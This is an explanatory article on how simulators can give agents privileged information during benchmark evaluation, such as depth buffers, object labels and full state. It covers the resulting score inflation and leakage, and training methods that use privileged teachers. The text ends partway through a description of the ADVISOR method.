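# Restricting privileged simulator information when agents are evaluated

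## What a simulator can show an agent

Privileged simulator information is anything a simulator can give an agent beyond the inputs that the rules of a test allow. A simulator is a program that keeps track of a virtual world, such as a house, a road or a video game level, and computes what happens next. An agent is a program that acts in that world. Because the simulator computes the whole world, it holds an exact record of it, which researchers call the ground truth. That record includes facts that a robot with a camera or a person at a screen could only estimate, such as the distance to a wall, the identity of an object in a dark corner, or the agent's position on the map. Many competitions let developers use these facts freely in training but withhold them from the agent during scored runs.

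### Observation, action and score

In a test of this kind, the simulator sends the agent some data about the world, the agent returns an action such as "turn left", and the simulator updates the world. This repeats until the episode (one complete attempt at the task) ends. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial description of a state, which may omit information. When the world is in state $s_t$ at step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ drawn from that state. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, then picks an action $a_t$ based on what the agent has received so far. The next state $s_{t+1}$ depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$. For example, a monster behind a door is part of $s_t$ and will attack even if $o_t$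 contains no trace of it.

The score comes from a separate piece of code, and that code needs the ground truth. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *Habitat*, presented a simulator of scanned indoor spaces and a task in which a virtual robot must reach given coordinates in a building it has never visited. An episode succeeds if the robot stops within 0.2 metres of the goal. The grade is SPL, success weighted by path length:

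$$\text{SPL} = S \cdot \frac{l}{\max(p, l)}$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $l$ is the length of the shortest possible path, and $p$ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that succeeds but travels 20 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 0.5. Benchmarks report the average over many episodes. The evaluation code needs the exact layout of the building to calculate $l$, and Habitat's record of an episode can even include the shortest path itself. During every scored run, this information is therefore in the same software that produces the agent's inputs. Since no rule can remove it from the simulator, rules can only control the routes by which it might reach the agent.

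Images, numerical variables, identifiers, files and error messages can all be channels, or routes by which information passes from the simulator to the agent. In Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for connecting agents to simulated environments, each step returns an observation, a reward and a dictionary called "info" for diagnostics. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, says on its *Env* page that this dictionary may contain variables hidden from the observation. In the sample loop on its *Basic Usage* page, a comment describes a policy that uses both the observation and the info. A competition rule that restricts "observations" but overlooks the dictionary therefore leaves a second channel open.

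The standard observation consists of the inputs that a benchmark's rules allow the agent to use during scoring. Privileged information is anything else the simulator can supply. A task is incomplete until its standard observation is defined. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), a set of recommendations for testing agents that search for household objects, points out that "find a chair" is far from a full specification, though it sounds like one. Until the agent's actions and observations are fixed, two laboratories can run the same task and get different results.

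### One frame of Doom

Doom is a first-person shooting game from 1993. *ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016) turned it into a research platform on which programs play from the screen image. It was a reaction to earlier agents for shooting games, which worked from lists of wall positions, enemies and items that are "usually inaccessible to human players". Later versions of ViZDoom nevertheless offer nearly all of this information as an option, which makes the platform a convenient example of what a simulator can reveal to an agent.

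Suppose the player stands in a corridor with a zombie four metres away at the far end, a medikit on the floor to the left and a doorway on the right. At the default resolution, the screen buffer, which holds the ordinary picture, has 320 by 240 pixels. In a typical colour format, each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, which makes 230,400 numbers in total. The buffer contains no label for the zombie and no measure of its distance, so the agent has to work out both from the pixels.

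The depth buffer is a second image, the same size as the colour picture, in which each pixel gives the distance from the camera to the surface at that point. In the colour picture, a small patch of grey could be a nearby brick or a distant wall, and an agent has to learn the cues (texture, perspective, change as it moves) that separate the two. With the depth buffer, it can read the distance directly, and a doorway appears as a block of large values between smaller ones. ViZDoom stores each value in 8 bits, which allows only 256 levels, but the values are free of the mistakes that a vision system makes in bad light or against an unfamiliar texture.

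With the labels buffer, an agent no longer has to recognize objects from the image. Each pixel holds a number identifying the object it belongs to, so the zombie becomes a clean silhouette in a single value. The same switch also turns on a list describing each labeled object. According to the Farama Foundation's *GameState* reference, each entry gives the object's name, category (such as "Monster" or "Weapon"), bounding box, unique identifier, three-coordinate position in the world, orientation and velocity. An agent that also has its own position can use the list to find the zombie's distance without a depth buffer. It can use the identifier to follow one zombie among several from frame to frame, and the velocity to aim ahead of a moving target after a single frame.

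The fourth view is the top-down map, or automap, which removes much of the problem of working out where the agent is (localization). Without it, an agent in a corridor that looks like six others would have to remember its turns and compare what it passes with what it passed earlier. How much the map reveals depends on which of the four modes listed on the Farama Foundation's *Enums* page is used. The normal mode draws only the architecture that the player has already seen, which is close to what a person gets by opening the map in the original game. The second draws the whole level, including unexplored areas. The third adds every object as an arrow pointing the way it faces, and the fourth puts a box around each object to show its size. In the last three modes, the agent no longer needs to explore to learn the layout, and in the last two it can also see monsters in the next room.

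All these buffers are off by default, and one line of configuration turns each of them on, as the Farama Foundation's *DoomGame* reference shows. Two more switches give information from beyond the frame. One returns every object in the level, and the other returns the layout as line segments, each marked as blocking movement or not. The code can be confusing because ViZDoom predates the usual vocabulary and calls its observations "states", as the Farama Foundation's *APIs and wrappers* page explains. The "get state" command gives the agent an observation in the sense used here, and its contents depend on which switches are on.

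### Why the extra views are cheap

None of this requires measurement, because to colour a pixel the engine must first determine which surface lies behind it and how large that surface should appear, which depends on its distance. The Doom Wiki's *Doom rendering engine* article describes how Doom draws its walls as vertical columns of texture, taken from the geometry of the map, and tracks which parts of the screen solid walls already fill so that it can skip whatever lies behind them. By the time a column reaches the screen, the program has already computed its distance. An extra buffer mostly stores numbers that the engine would otherwise discard. Habitat's renderer can similarly produce colour, depth and object masks in a single pass. For a real photograph, someone would need a laser scanner to get the depth and would have to outline the objects by hand.

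Extra views do slow a simulator down. Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski (2018), in *ViZDoom Competitions*, reported up to 2,500 frames per second at the default resolution and named resolution and the additional buffers as the main influences on speed. In one of Savva and colleagues' tests of Habitat, with a single process and small images, the simulator delivered 3,919 frames per second in colour. Adding depth roughly halved that to 1,777, and adding object masks as well reduced it to 396. They traced the last drop to the dataset, which stores its object labels on separate and much more detailed 3D models, and expected to fix it. Even these slowdowns may matter little for training. Wydmuch and colleagues note that, at low resolutions, drawing a frame takes negligible time compared with the computation that updates a neural network of any reasonable size. Speed therefore gives a developer little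 reason to leave the extra views off.

### Poses, point clouds and scene graphs

BEHAVIOR, a Stanford benchmark of simulated household chores, tests robots on tasks such as turning on a radio. Its *Benchmark Setup* page describes simplified versions in which the agent receives its own location, a list of the objects present, a full scene graph, or anything else the simulator can report. A scene graph is a structured description of the objects, their properties and their relations, for instance that a cup is dirty and stands on a table. The page offers these versions as legitimate experiments for people who want to study planning or control without solving vision first. The extra information is a problem only when a score that relied on it is mistaken for a result on the full task.

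Object poses are probably the most directly useful information for a robot arm. A pose is an object's position and orientation, and a robot that receives a cup's pose can compute a grasp without looking for the cup. A simulator can also show an agent object state, such as whether a radio is on. BEHAVIOR's score is the share of goal conditions that hold at the end of the episode, so an agent with access to object state could check its work against much the same facts that the scoring code uses.

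A simulator can give an agent its exact global pose, which the agent can't reliably work out by adding up its own movements. Savva and colleagues explain that this method fails even in a simulator with perfect motors, because an agent that orders a step of 0.25 metres may hit a wall, slide along it and end up somewhere else. Such errors can accumulate over an episode of up to 500 actions, and an exact position reading removes them at every step.

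A point cloud is a set of points in space that trace the surfaces of a scene. A full-scene cloud includes surfaces such as the far side of a sofa and the inside of the next room. A robot can also build a point cloud from its own depth camera, which covers only what the camera has faced. Stanford's *Evaluation and Rules* page for the first BEHAVIOR challenge, in 2025, barred the full-scene cloud from the standard track but accepted one built from the robot's own camera. The two can have exactly the same file format, but their points come from different sources.

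### Privileged relative to which rules?

Whether a signal counts as privileged depends on the kind of agent the organizers have in mind. The Doom contests barred the depth buffer during matches because their organizers wanted bots that play from the picture, as people do. Habitat's organizers had a robot in mind, and robots often carry depth cameras. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2019* had one track for colour images alone and another for RGB-D (colour plus depth), so depth was part of the standard observation in only one of them. BEHAVIOR also allows depth. Kempka and colleagues had suggested from the start that Doom's depth buffer could stand in for the distance sensors of mobile robots.

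Evaluations also differ on whether an agent may know its position. AI Habitat's *Habitat Navigation Challenge 2023* (2023) gives every agent a noiseless GPS and compass, whereas BEHAVIOR forbids using the robot's global pose. ViZDoom also has a "no cheat" flag that withholds the player's position, orientation and velocity and fills the depth and labels buffers with noise. The flag's documented restrictions do not extend to health and ammunition, which a human player can read at the bottom of the screen.

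A benchmark can also change which information it allows. In 2025, BEHAVIOR's standard track included ground-truth segmentation, the household counterpart of Doom's labels buffer, but Stanford's *Evaluation and Rules* page lists it among the forbidden inputs for 2026. A claim that an agent "used privileged information" should therefore name the benchmark and the year. A signal in the standard observation may still be unrealistic. Habitat's depth sensor and GPS were both idealized in 2019, and Savva and colleagues planned to add noise to the depth sensor and stop supplying continuous GPS updates.

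### A different problem: contamination

Privileged information is different from test-set contamination, though people sometimes confuse them. Privileged information concerns what an agent receives while it acts, whereas contamination occurs earlier, when the agent's training includes test material. Google's *RxR-Habitat Competition*, in which agents follow written directions through buildings, has a separate rule for each. Developers may not use the test environments in training in any way, and every submitted path must come from a single attempt with "only local, sequential observations (like a person would)". BEHAVIOR's 2025 rules show the distinction more clearly, since they permitted privileged information in training but forbade collecting training data on the evaluation instances.

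Restricting an agent's inputs and testing it on unseen maps prevent different advantages, as Doom shows. Wydmuch and colleagues describe a contest with one track on a map that entrants knew in advance, where an agent could memorize the layout, and a second track on maps that no entrant had seen. Limiting an agent's input to the picture does not remove a layout stored in its parameters, but a new map makes that knowledge useless. An agent that reads the automap would do just as well on a new map, so the organizers have to block its access to the automap. The two advantages can also combine, as when an agent receives the level's name along with the picture. The name reveals nothing to an agent that has never encountered the level, but it can be as useful as a map to one that trained on it.

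## Why extra information at evaluation changes what a score means

Privileged information changes the problem an agent must solve, even when the world, the goal and the scoring code stay the same. It may raise the best achievable score but cannot lower it, and there is a short proof of this in decision theory.

### The best policy with and without the state

The standard model of acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) defines it by six components: states $S$, actions $A$, observations $\Theta$, the probabilities $T$ of moving from one state to another after each action, the probabilities $O$ of receiving each observation, and rewards $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. One of the paper's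 examples is a doctor who sees symptoms and test results but never the disease, and must choose between treating the patient now and ordering another test.

The agent's policy $\pi$ has to choose each action from the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, which contains past observations and actions but no states. Its value is the total reward it can expect over an episode of $N$ steps:

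$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\right]$$

Now let $\Pi_h$ be the set of all policies that use the history, and $\Pi_{h,s}$ the set of all policies that use the history and the true state. Every policy in $\Pi_h$ also belongs to $\Pi_{h,s}$, because an agent that receives the state can ignore it. Adding members to a set cannot lower its maximum, so

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_h} V(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{h,s}} V(\pi)$$

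Decision theorists call the difference between the two sides the value of information. The intuition, in Hauskrecht's words, is that "we cannot get a better solution with less information".

The result also holds for agents that receive the state in place of the usual observations, and so have no observation history, because such an agent can generate its own observations. At each step it draws one at random, using the probabilities in $O$ for the state it sees, and acts as the restricted policy would. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses a formal version of this argument, in which every controller that works from observations has a counterpart that works from the full state and moves through the states with the same probabilities.

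A single decision shows where the extra value comes from. Let $b(s)$ be the probability that the agent assigns to state $s$. Then

$$\max_a \sum_s b(s) R(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_s b(s) \max_a R(s,a)$$

The agent picks one action for all the states it might be in on the left side, and a separate action for each state on the right. The two sides are equal when a single action is best in every state, so information that would not change the agent's action has no value. For example, a Doom agent that should shoot anything that moves gains little from a list of the monsters' names.

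Full state also makes the best policy much easier to find. Hauskrecht notes that efficient methods exist for the fully observable problem. For the restricted problem, nobody knows an efficient general method when the number of steps is fixed, and no algorithm can solve every case when it is unlimited. He tried several exact methods on a 20-room maze, where a robot checks for walls with sensors that are right 75 to 89 percent of the time, and none could solve it. Nobody can calculate the best restricted score for a benchmark set in whole houses and subtract it from the best informed score, so researchers have to estimate the effect of extra information by experiment.

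### Two doors

Suppose the goal is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Choosing the correct door gives the agent a reward of 1, and choosing the other gives 0. Before choosing, the agent can look, which reveals where the goal is but reduces its reward by 0.2.

An agent that receives the simulator's labels can open the right door without looking, and it scores 1.0. Without the labels, an agent that guesses averages 0.5 and an agent that looks first scores $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, so looking first is the best restricted policy. The gap of 0.2 between the informed agent and this policy is the inflation, the part of the informed agent's score that comes from the labels. It equals the penalty for looking, which the labels let the informed agent avoid.

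If looking lowers the score by $c$, the gap is $c$ or 0.5, whichever is smaller, because an agent does better to guess when the penalty exceeds 0.5. The inflation therefore depends on how hard it is to get the same fact by permitted means. If looking carries no penalty and always gives the right answer, the labels add nothing to the score. If looking carries a penalty of 0.2 and gives the right answer only nine times in ten, the best restricted score drops to 0.7 and the gap grows to 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from the penalty and 0.1 from wrong answers.

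*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses a nearly identical problem with a tiger behind one of the doors. The payoffs are again 1 and 0, and listening for the tiger costs 0.1. An agent that knows the tiger's location never listens, whereas the best policy for an agent that does not know is to listen first. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) has a version with three or more doors, where an expert who knows the good door opens it at once. The privileged agent therefore behaves differently as well as scoring higher. The first paper also describes a variant with no listening, in which the left door pays 2 when it is correct and the right door pays 1. An informed agent averages 1.5 there, while an uninformed agent can average at most 1, by always opening the left door.

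Such differences in behaviour can put a leaderboard in the wrong order. Suppose one entrant's agent reads the labels and another's looks. A table that ignores their inputs ranks the label-reader first, by 1.0 to 0.8. Without the labels, the label-reader can only guess, because it never learned to look, so its score falls to 0.5 and it ranks second. The 0.2 gap in the original table is how much the labels raise the best achievable score, but they raised this agent's score by 0.5.

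### When more inputs lower the score

The inequality compares the best policies of each kind, but training doesn't always find the best policy. A trained agent with more inputs can score lower than one with fewer if it learns to rely on the wrong inputs.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a network that learns to drive by copying a person. If its picture includes the dashboard, the network can learn to brake when the brake light is on. That rule fits the recordings almost perfectly, since the light comes on whenever the driver brakes. On the road it is useless, because the light stays off until the car is already braking. A network that never sees the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrian in front of the car.

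They tested the idea by adding the agent's previous action to its inputs in two control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. In the control tasks, the comparison agents received random noise in place of the previous action. In the games, both groups saw the ordinary picture, but the agents with the extra input also saw a small symbol showing the previous action. Both groups had the same network design and learned from the same demonstrations. The agents without the extra input approached the expert's performance as demonstrations increased, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to catch up, or never did. In Pong, the agent with the extra input was better at predicting the expert's moves on recordings held back from training, but worse at playing.

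de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past path scored 144.92 on distance driven, against 268.95 for one without it, and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied widely, but the network with more information also needed more interventions. Seven years later the problem persists. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem", and notes that each known case has needed either its own fix or the expensive remedy of asking the expert for more guidance during training.

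In all these cases, the agent learned by imitation and the harmful input was a trace of its own past. The cases show that extra information can hurt, but they are weak evidence about how often a depth buffer or an object list would do so. Benchmark organizers therefore cannot allow privileged inputs and correct for them by deducting a fixed penalty from the score, because the same input might add 0.5 to one agent's score and lower another's. A low score also does not show that an agent used only the standard observation.

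### Which features are legitimate?

Statisticians have a theory of a closely related fault called leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target of a prediction that should not legitimately be available to the model. A feature, meaning one of a model's inputs, can be accurate and highly predictive and still be illegitimate. To decide whether a feature is legitimate, Kaufman and colleagues start from an explicit statement of what the model is for, and they recommend what they call a learn-predict separation in handling the data. One controversy behind their work was a 2011 contest to predict links in an anonymized social network, which the winners won partly by working out who the anonymous users were.

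The problem is common in published science. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They sort leakage into eight types, and the one closest to privileged simulator information is the use of illegitimate features. Their example is a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. The link is real, but a doctor assessing a new patient would not have that information, and if the doctor did have it, there would be little left to predict. Similarly, an object's exact position in a simulator is true and bears directly on the right action, but a robot entering a strange house would not have it.

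Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide illegitimate features into subtypes, because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem and judging it requires knowledge of the field. They ask researchers to specify which features suit the task and to justify the choice. The organizers of a simulator benchmark specify the features when they define its standard observation, but they justify the choice only if they also state the claim about the world that makes those inputs the right ones.

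The same pixels can be legitimate input in one setting and not in another. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a guide to the problem, describes an image model that learns to read the display printed over a camera picture and ignores the target in the scene. Its measured accuracy won't carry over to pictures without the display. In Doom, by contrast, every player sees the health and ammunition figures at the bottom of the screen, so an agent that reads them is playing the game properly. The guide also warns against using the word "leakage" for tasks that are merely hard. If a restricted agent misses a monster in a dark corridor, that difficulty is part of the task, and the organizers don't need to help the agent with it.

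*Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) criticizes existing classifications of leakage, including Kapoor and Narayanan's, for neglecting the kind of learning involved. When a model only has to label a fixed set of cases that the modeller already has, practices that would be leakage elsewhere can be valid. The paper also separates leakage from other sources of bias, such as an unrepresentative test set, which gives a misleading score even though no forbidden information reaches the model. This distinction applies well to simulators. A benchmark with ten easy houses may inflate every agent's score, and withholding the map will not correct that.

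Kapoor and Narayanan observe that in a prediction contest an impartial organizer holds the test data and entrants cannot see it before the end. This secrecy is not enough in a simulator contest, because the software can give each agent the answer at every step even if the organizers keep the test buildings hidden until the final day.

### Human, robot or full state

If the inputs an agent may legitimately use depend on the claim its score is meant to support, people who want to make different claims will permit different inputs. Benchmark designers have variously argued for giving agents what a human player sees, what a real robot could sense, or the simulator's full state.

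The human standard is most justified when an agent's score will be compared with human scores. The comparison is useful only if the person and the program faced the same uncertainty, which is much of the challenge in many games. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews several disputes of this kind. OpenAI's agent for the team game Dota 2 received the health and attack strength of every visible unit at every moment, whereas a human has to click on the units one by one. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II in private matches while it could observe the whole map at once, except for areas the game conceals. Its developers then required it to move a camera around the map as people do, and it lost a live match to one of the same players. A single match cannot show that the camera caused the defeat, but Canaan and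 colleagues see the change as an effort to remove one source of unfairness.

A program and a person can receive the same inputs and still compete on unequal terms. AlphaStar's critics complained mainly about its extremely efficient control of many units at once, which a camera view does little to limit. Canaan and colleagues conclude that no completely fair comparison between people and machines is possible. They also report a counter-argument by a commentator named Huang that if the research is meant to solve real problems, it is good for a program to exploit its advantages as a machine. Huang was writing about control, but the reasoning applies equally to inputs, since there is no reason to remove a self-driving car's laser scanner just because human drivers don't have one.

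Supporters of the robot standard want a score to predict what will happen on a physical machine, so they allow any signal that the machine could produce and forbid the rest. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) gives the example of a navigation task in which distances to nearby obstacles are available in training, although the final system will have only images. Li and colleagues note more generally that simulators usually supply the full state, while a robot's sensors may be noisy or incomplete. *RAIL* (2026) explains that if a policy uses variables that the robot's observations do not reveal, there may be no policy restricted to those observations that can match its decisions, however well the robot is programmed.

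This standard's weakness is that "a real robot" could be almost any robot. Depth cameras are common, but beacons that let a robot locate itself, which a warehouse can install, are rare in homes. Even a signal of the right type may be unrealistically accurate, like the noiseless GPS in Habitat. The standard works only if the organizers describe a particular robot, including its sensors' errors.

Supplying the full state can help researchers diagnose why an agent fails. An agent that does not fetch a cup gets the same score whether it failed to recognize the cup or recognized it but planned badly. If the simulator supplies the objects and their positions, researchers can measure planning and control separately from recognition, and improve planning without waiting for better vision. The full-state score also serves as a ceiling, since the best restricted agent cannot outperform the best informed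 one. An agent that does poorly even with full state probably has a problem beyond perception.

### Reporting both scores

Supporters of full-state testing can object that a rule withholding the state hides the cause of failure. The two-door example supports this objection. Suppose an agent averages 0.3. It might take the look, which lowers its score by 0.2, then fail to recognize the goal and have to guess. Or it might take the look and recognize the goal perfectly, but walk through the wrong door half the time. Both faults give $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. Once the labels are available, an agent with only the first fault can score 1.0, while an agent with the second can't get above 0.5.

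Researchers can test agents both with and without privileged information and report the results separately. Competitions can run separate tracks, as BEHAVIOR has. Runs with privileged information remain just as useful for diagnosis when a restricted score is also reported. The restricted score should decide the ranking, because it is the one relevant to the benchmark's claim.

A gap between an agent's scores with and without the labels can come from bad decisions as well as poor vision. An agent with excellent vision will still score 0.5 without the labels and 1.0 with them if it never chooses to look. Full state removes the need both to gather information and to interpret it, so a full-state test leaves out an important part of planning.

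A narrower test can tell these faults apart. The agent still incurs the same penalty for looking, and the simulator labels the goal only after the agent has looked. An agent with poor vision then rises to 0.8, while one that never looks stays at 0.5. ViZDoom's options allow a similar test. The labels buffer identifies only the objects in the current frame, so the agent still has to explore, whereas the list of every object in the level removes that need.

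A network trained on pictures has no input for an object list, so researchers often have to train a second agent, and the difference between the two scores then reflects the training as well as the information. For this reason, de Haan and colleagues kept the network design and the demonstrations the same, and the extra input still lowered the scores. A small or negative gap between two trained agents may mean only that the agent with the extra information did not learn to use it well.

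## Training with privileged information and acting without it

If an agent receives only the picture during scoring, its score supports the claim that the finished agent can play from the picture, whatever information its developers used to train it. Rules can therefore consistently restrict privileged information during evaluation while allowing it during training.

Privileged information also goes out of date. The labels buffer from a training run cannot be used to predict where the monsters will stand in a future episode. The trained network's parameters can store a general skill, such as telling a zombie from a wall, but not that episode's state. Only information that stays the same from training to evaluation, such as a map that entrants know in advance, does not go out of date.

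Developers want the extra information because training from pictures alone is hard. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by cheating*, describe it as two difficult tasks at once, learning to see and learning to act. With the simulator's own record of the scene, an agent can learn to act without first learning to see. A ban on such training would also be hard to enforce because entrants train on their own computers, whereas organizers can run the evaluation themselves.

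Developers want to benefit from privileged input during training without making the final agent depend on it. They therefore use it only in parts of the training setup that they can remove afterwards, such as an answer key, a teacher or a critic.

### Privileged information as an answer key

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist named the idea "learning using privileged information" in 2009, in work on classifiers rather than agents. In ordinary supervised learning, each training example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct answer. Vapnik and Vashist used triplets $(x, x^*, y)$, where $x^*$ is an additional description available only in training. The learned rule $f(x)$ still uses only the ordinary input. For example, a program could learn to diagnose tumours from biopsy images with a pathologist's written notes as $x^*$, and later diagnose new patients from the images alone.

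$x^*$ can help even though $f$ never receives it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of related methods for language models, explains that the privileged information in this framework serves only to identify which training examples are difficult. If the notes describe an image as ambiguous, the learning program can tolerate an error on it rather than distort the whole rule to fit one case.

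*Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lample and Chaplot, 2016) describes a Doom experiment in which the privileged information was a single yes-or-no fact. The first agent learned from the picture and the reward. A convolutional network extracted visual features from each frame and passed them to an LSTM, a network with a memory, which chose the action. In deathmatches, where players score by killing opponents, the agent fired indiscriminately. A small penalty for using ammunition did not stop it, and a large one produced agents that never fired. Lample and Chaplot reasoned that the agent could not accurately detect enemies.

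They modified the game engine so that every training frame came with a record of what was visible in it, and they used one item from this record, a flag showing whether an enemy was in view. The flag was not an input to the agent. They attached a second branch to the convolutional network, which had to predict the flag from the picture, and trained it together with the branch that chose actions. If $y$ is 1 when an enemy is in view and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the predicted probability of an enemy, the second branch adds this penalty, called the cross-entropy, to the training objective:

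$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

When an enemy is in view, a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the penalty and a prediction of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training reduces the penalty partly by adjusting the convolutional layers that both branches share. As those layers get better at detecting enemies, the LSTM receives more useful features.

Within a few hours of training, the predictions were about 90 percent accurate. After 65 hours, the network with the extra branch had a best kill-to-death ratio above 4.0, compared with below 2.0 for the network without it. These figures come from a single map that the agent had trained on, with a rocket launcher as the only weapon, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other settings, but Lample and Chaplot report an improvement in every scenario they tried.

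They also tried predicting the flag with a separate network and feeding the prediction to the LSTM, but this did no better than the original agent. So the flag seems to have helped by improving the agent's vision, and knowing the flag's value seems to have added little by itself.

The simulator's flag is unavailable during evaluation, but the agent can keep the branch that predicts it. The complete agent, Arnold, which took second place in both tracks of the 2016 Visual Doom competition, had one network for fighting and another for exploring. It switched to the exploring network when the branch detected no enemy or the agent had no ammunition left. This is allowed because the agent predicts the flag from the picture. Reading the same flag from the game engine would have broken the rule, even if the switching code were identical.

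### Learning from a teacher that has the map

Chen and colleagues gave the privileged information to a separate agent. They worked in CARLA, a driving simulator, and trained in two stages.

In the first stage, a privileged agent receives a map of the 64 by 64 metres around the car. The map has seven layers, which mark the road, the lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and the three colours of traffic light, so the agent does not need to recognize any of these in camera images. The agent also receives the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". It outputs waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next, and a simple controller converts these into steering, throttle and braking. The agent learns by imitating about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot.

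In the second stage, this agent becomes the teacher. The student receives images from one forward-facing camera instead of the map and learns to output the same waypoints as the teacher. The developers then discard the teacher. The student has no input that could accept a map, so no part of its network has to be switched off before scoring.

Both stages train an agent by imitation, so it is not obvious why two should work better than one. Chen and colleagues tested versions of the method with parts removed. The test routes had several turns and no traffic, and the town and weather were new to the agents.

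| Training of the camera-only agent | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Imitates the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Two stages, with no further additions | 16% |
| Two stages, and the teacher also labels the student's own driving | 64% |
| Two stages, and the teacher gives waypoints for every command | 96% |
| Two stages with both additions | 100% |

The privileged stage alone did not help. The improvement came from two things that a trained teacher can do and a recording cannot. First, when the student drifts towards the pavement, the teacher can supply the correct waypoints from there, even though the autopilot never went near it. Researchers call this procedure DAgger: an expert labels the situations that the student itself gets into. Second, the teacher can give waypoints for all four possible commands in every frame, so a frame recorded during a left turn can also show the student how to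 turn right from the same position.

*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a later paper on privileged teachers in driving, summarizes this work as showing that imitating a privileged agent is significantly better than learning from raw sensors alone. The jump from 20 to 100 percent exaggerates that advantage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier direct methods relied heavily on adding noise to the training routes, which their own direct version did not do. The best earlier agent, CILRS, completed 92 percent of the same kind of routes, so the new student improved on it by 8 points. The improvement was larger on NoCrash, a benchmark that counts a serious collision as a failure. In dense traffic, again with a new town and new weather, CILRS completed 67 percent of the routes and the new student completed 85 percent.

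Chen and colleagues also built a more obvious design, in which one network draws the map from the camera picture and another drives from the map. It completed 62 percent of the routes in the new town and weather, even with noise in its training data. The predicted maps were good on recorded frames, but they were wrong in slightly unfamiliar scenes, which caused the driving network to fail.

Their results on a newer version of CARLA, with different graphics and pedestrian behaviour, help separate failures of vision from failures of driving. On empty streets in the new town and weather, the teacher completed every route and the student 70 percent, so the student's vision was the likely weakness. In dense traffic, the teacher completed only 45 percent and the student 39 percent. Better vision would probably have helped the student little there, because it was copying a teacher that failed on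 most routes.

### The imitation gap

Chen and colleagues' student could usually find in the camera picture what its teacher read from the map. Imitation goes wrong when the student has no way to recover what the teacher received. In the two-door example, where looking costs 0.2 and reveals the goal, a teacher with the simulator's labels opens the correct door immediately. Half of its demonstrations show the left door and half the right, and the student receives the same observation in all of them. If the student opens the left door with probability $p_L$ and the right with probability $p_R$, its average cross-entropy is

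$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_L - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_R$$

The imitation loss is smallest when both probabilities are one half, which leaves no probability for looking. The student therefore guesses and scores 0.5, although 0.8 was possible. More demonstrations or a larger network would not help, since the student already minimizes this loss. The problem is that the demonstrations never include a look, because the teacher never needs one.

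*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* proves the general result. Let $f(s)$ be the part of the state $s$ that the student receives. The best imitator of a teacher $\pi^{\text{teach}}$ then follows the policy

$$\pi^{\text{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^{\text{teach}}(s) \mid f(s) = o\right]$$

This policy averages the teacher's actions over all the states that produce the same observation. The imitation gap is the difference between this policy and the teacher's.

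Such an average can be worse than doing nothing. The paper's version of the door problem has four doors. One opens only with a secret code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and chooses it. The student learns to choose at random among the three doors that need no code, which gives an average reward of $(2-2-2)/3 \approx -0.67$. An agent without the teacher's knowledge should instead learn the code and collect 1 every time. In the experiment, the imitation methods averaged −0.59. Reinforcement learning without a teacher scored 0, since it did not find the code either.

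Another experiment in the paper varied how much farther the teacher could see than the student. Students with a fixed range of vision learned to search a grid for a goal by imitating a teacher with the same range or a longer one. Students became nearly optimal when the teacher had the same range, but performed much worse when the teacher's range was even slightly longer. The largest differences in range did not always produce the worst students, so the size of the difference does not precisely predict how much worse a student will perform.

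Language models can run into similar trouble. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student, but the teacher's copy also receives privileged information, such as a worked solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes experiments in which privileged information caused a relative drop of up to 17 percent in the results of models that reason before answering. The review attributes the drop to the kind of information the teacher received, not to self-distillation itself.

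### Correcting the student or weakening the teacher

The simplest remedy is to train the student with reinforcement learning after imitation, so that it can learn from the reward what the teacher never demonstrated. This often works, but it depends on the student trying the missing behaviour by chance. In the four-door problem, a student that has learned to ignore the coded door would have to return to it and enter the whole code correctly before receiving any reward.

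*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* proposes a more selective method, ADVISOR, which uses imitation only where the student is able to imitate. It trains an auxiliary policy by pure imitation and measures the distance $d$ between that policy and the teacher's in each state. Imitation then receives the weight

$$w = e^{-\alpha d}$$

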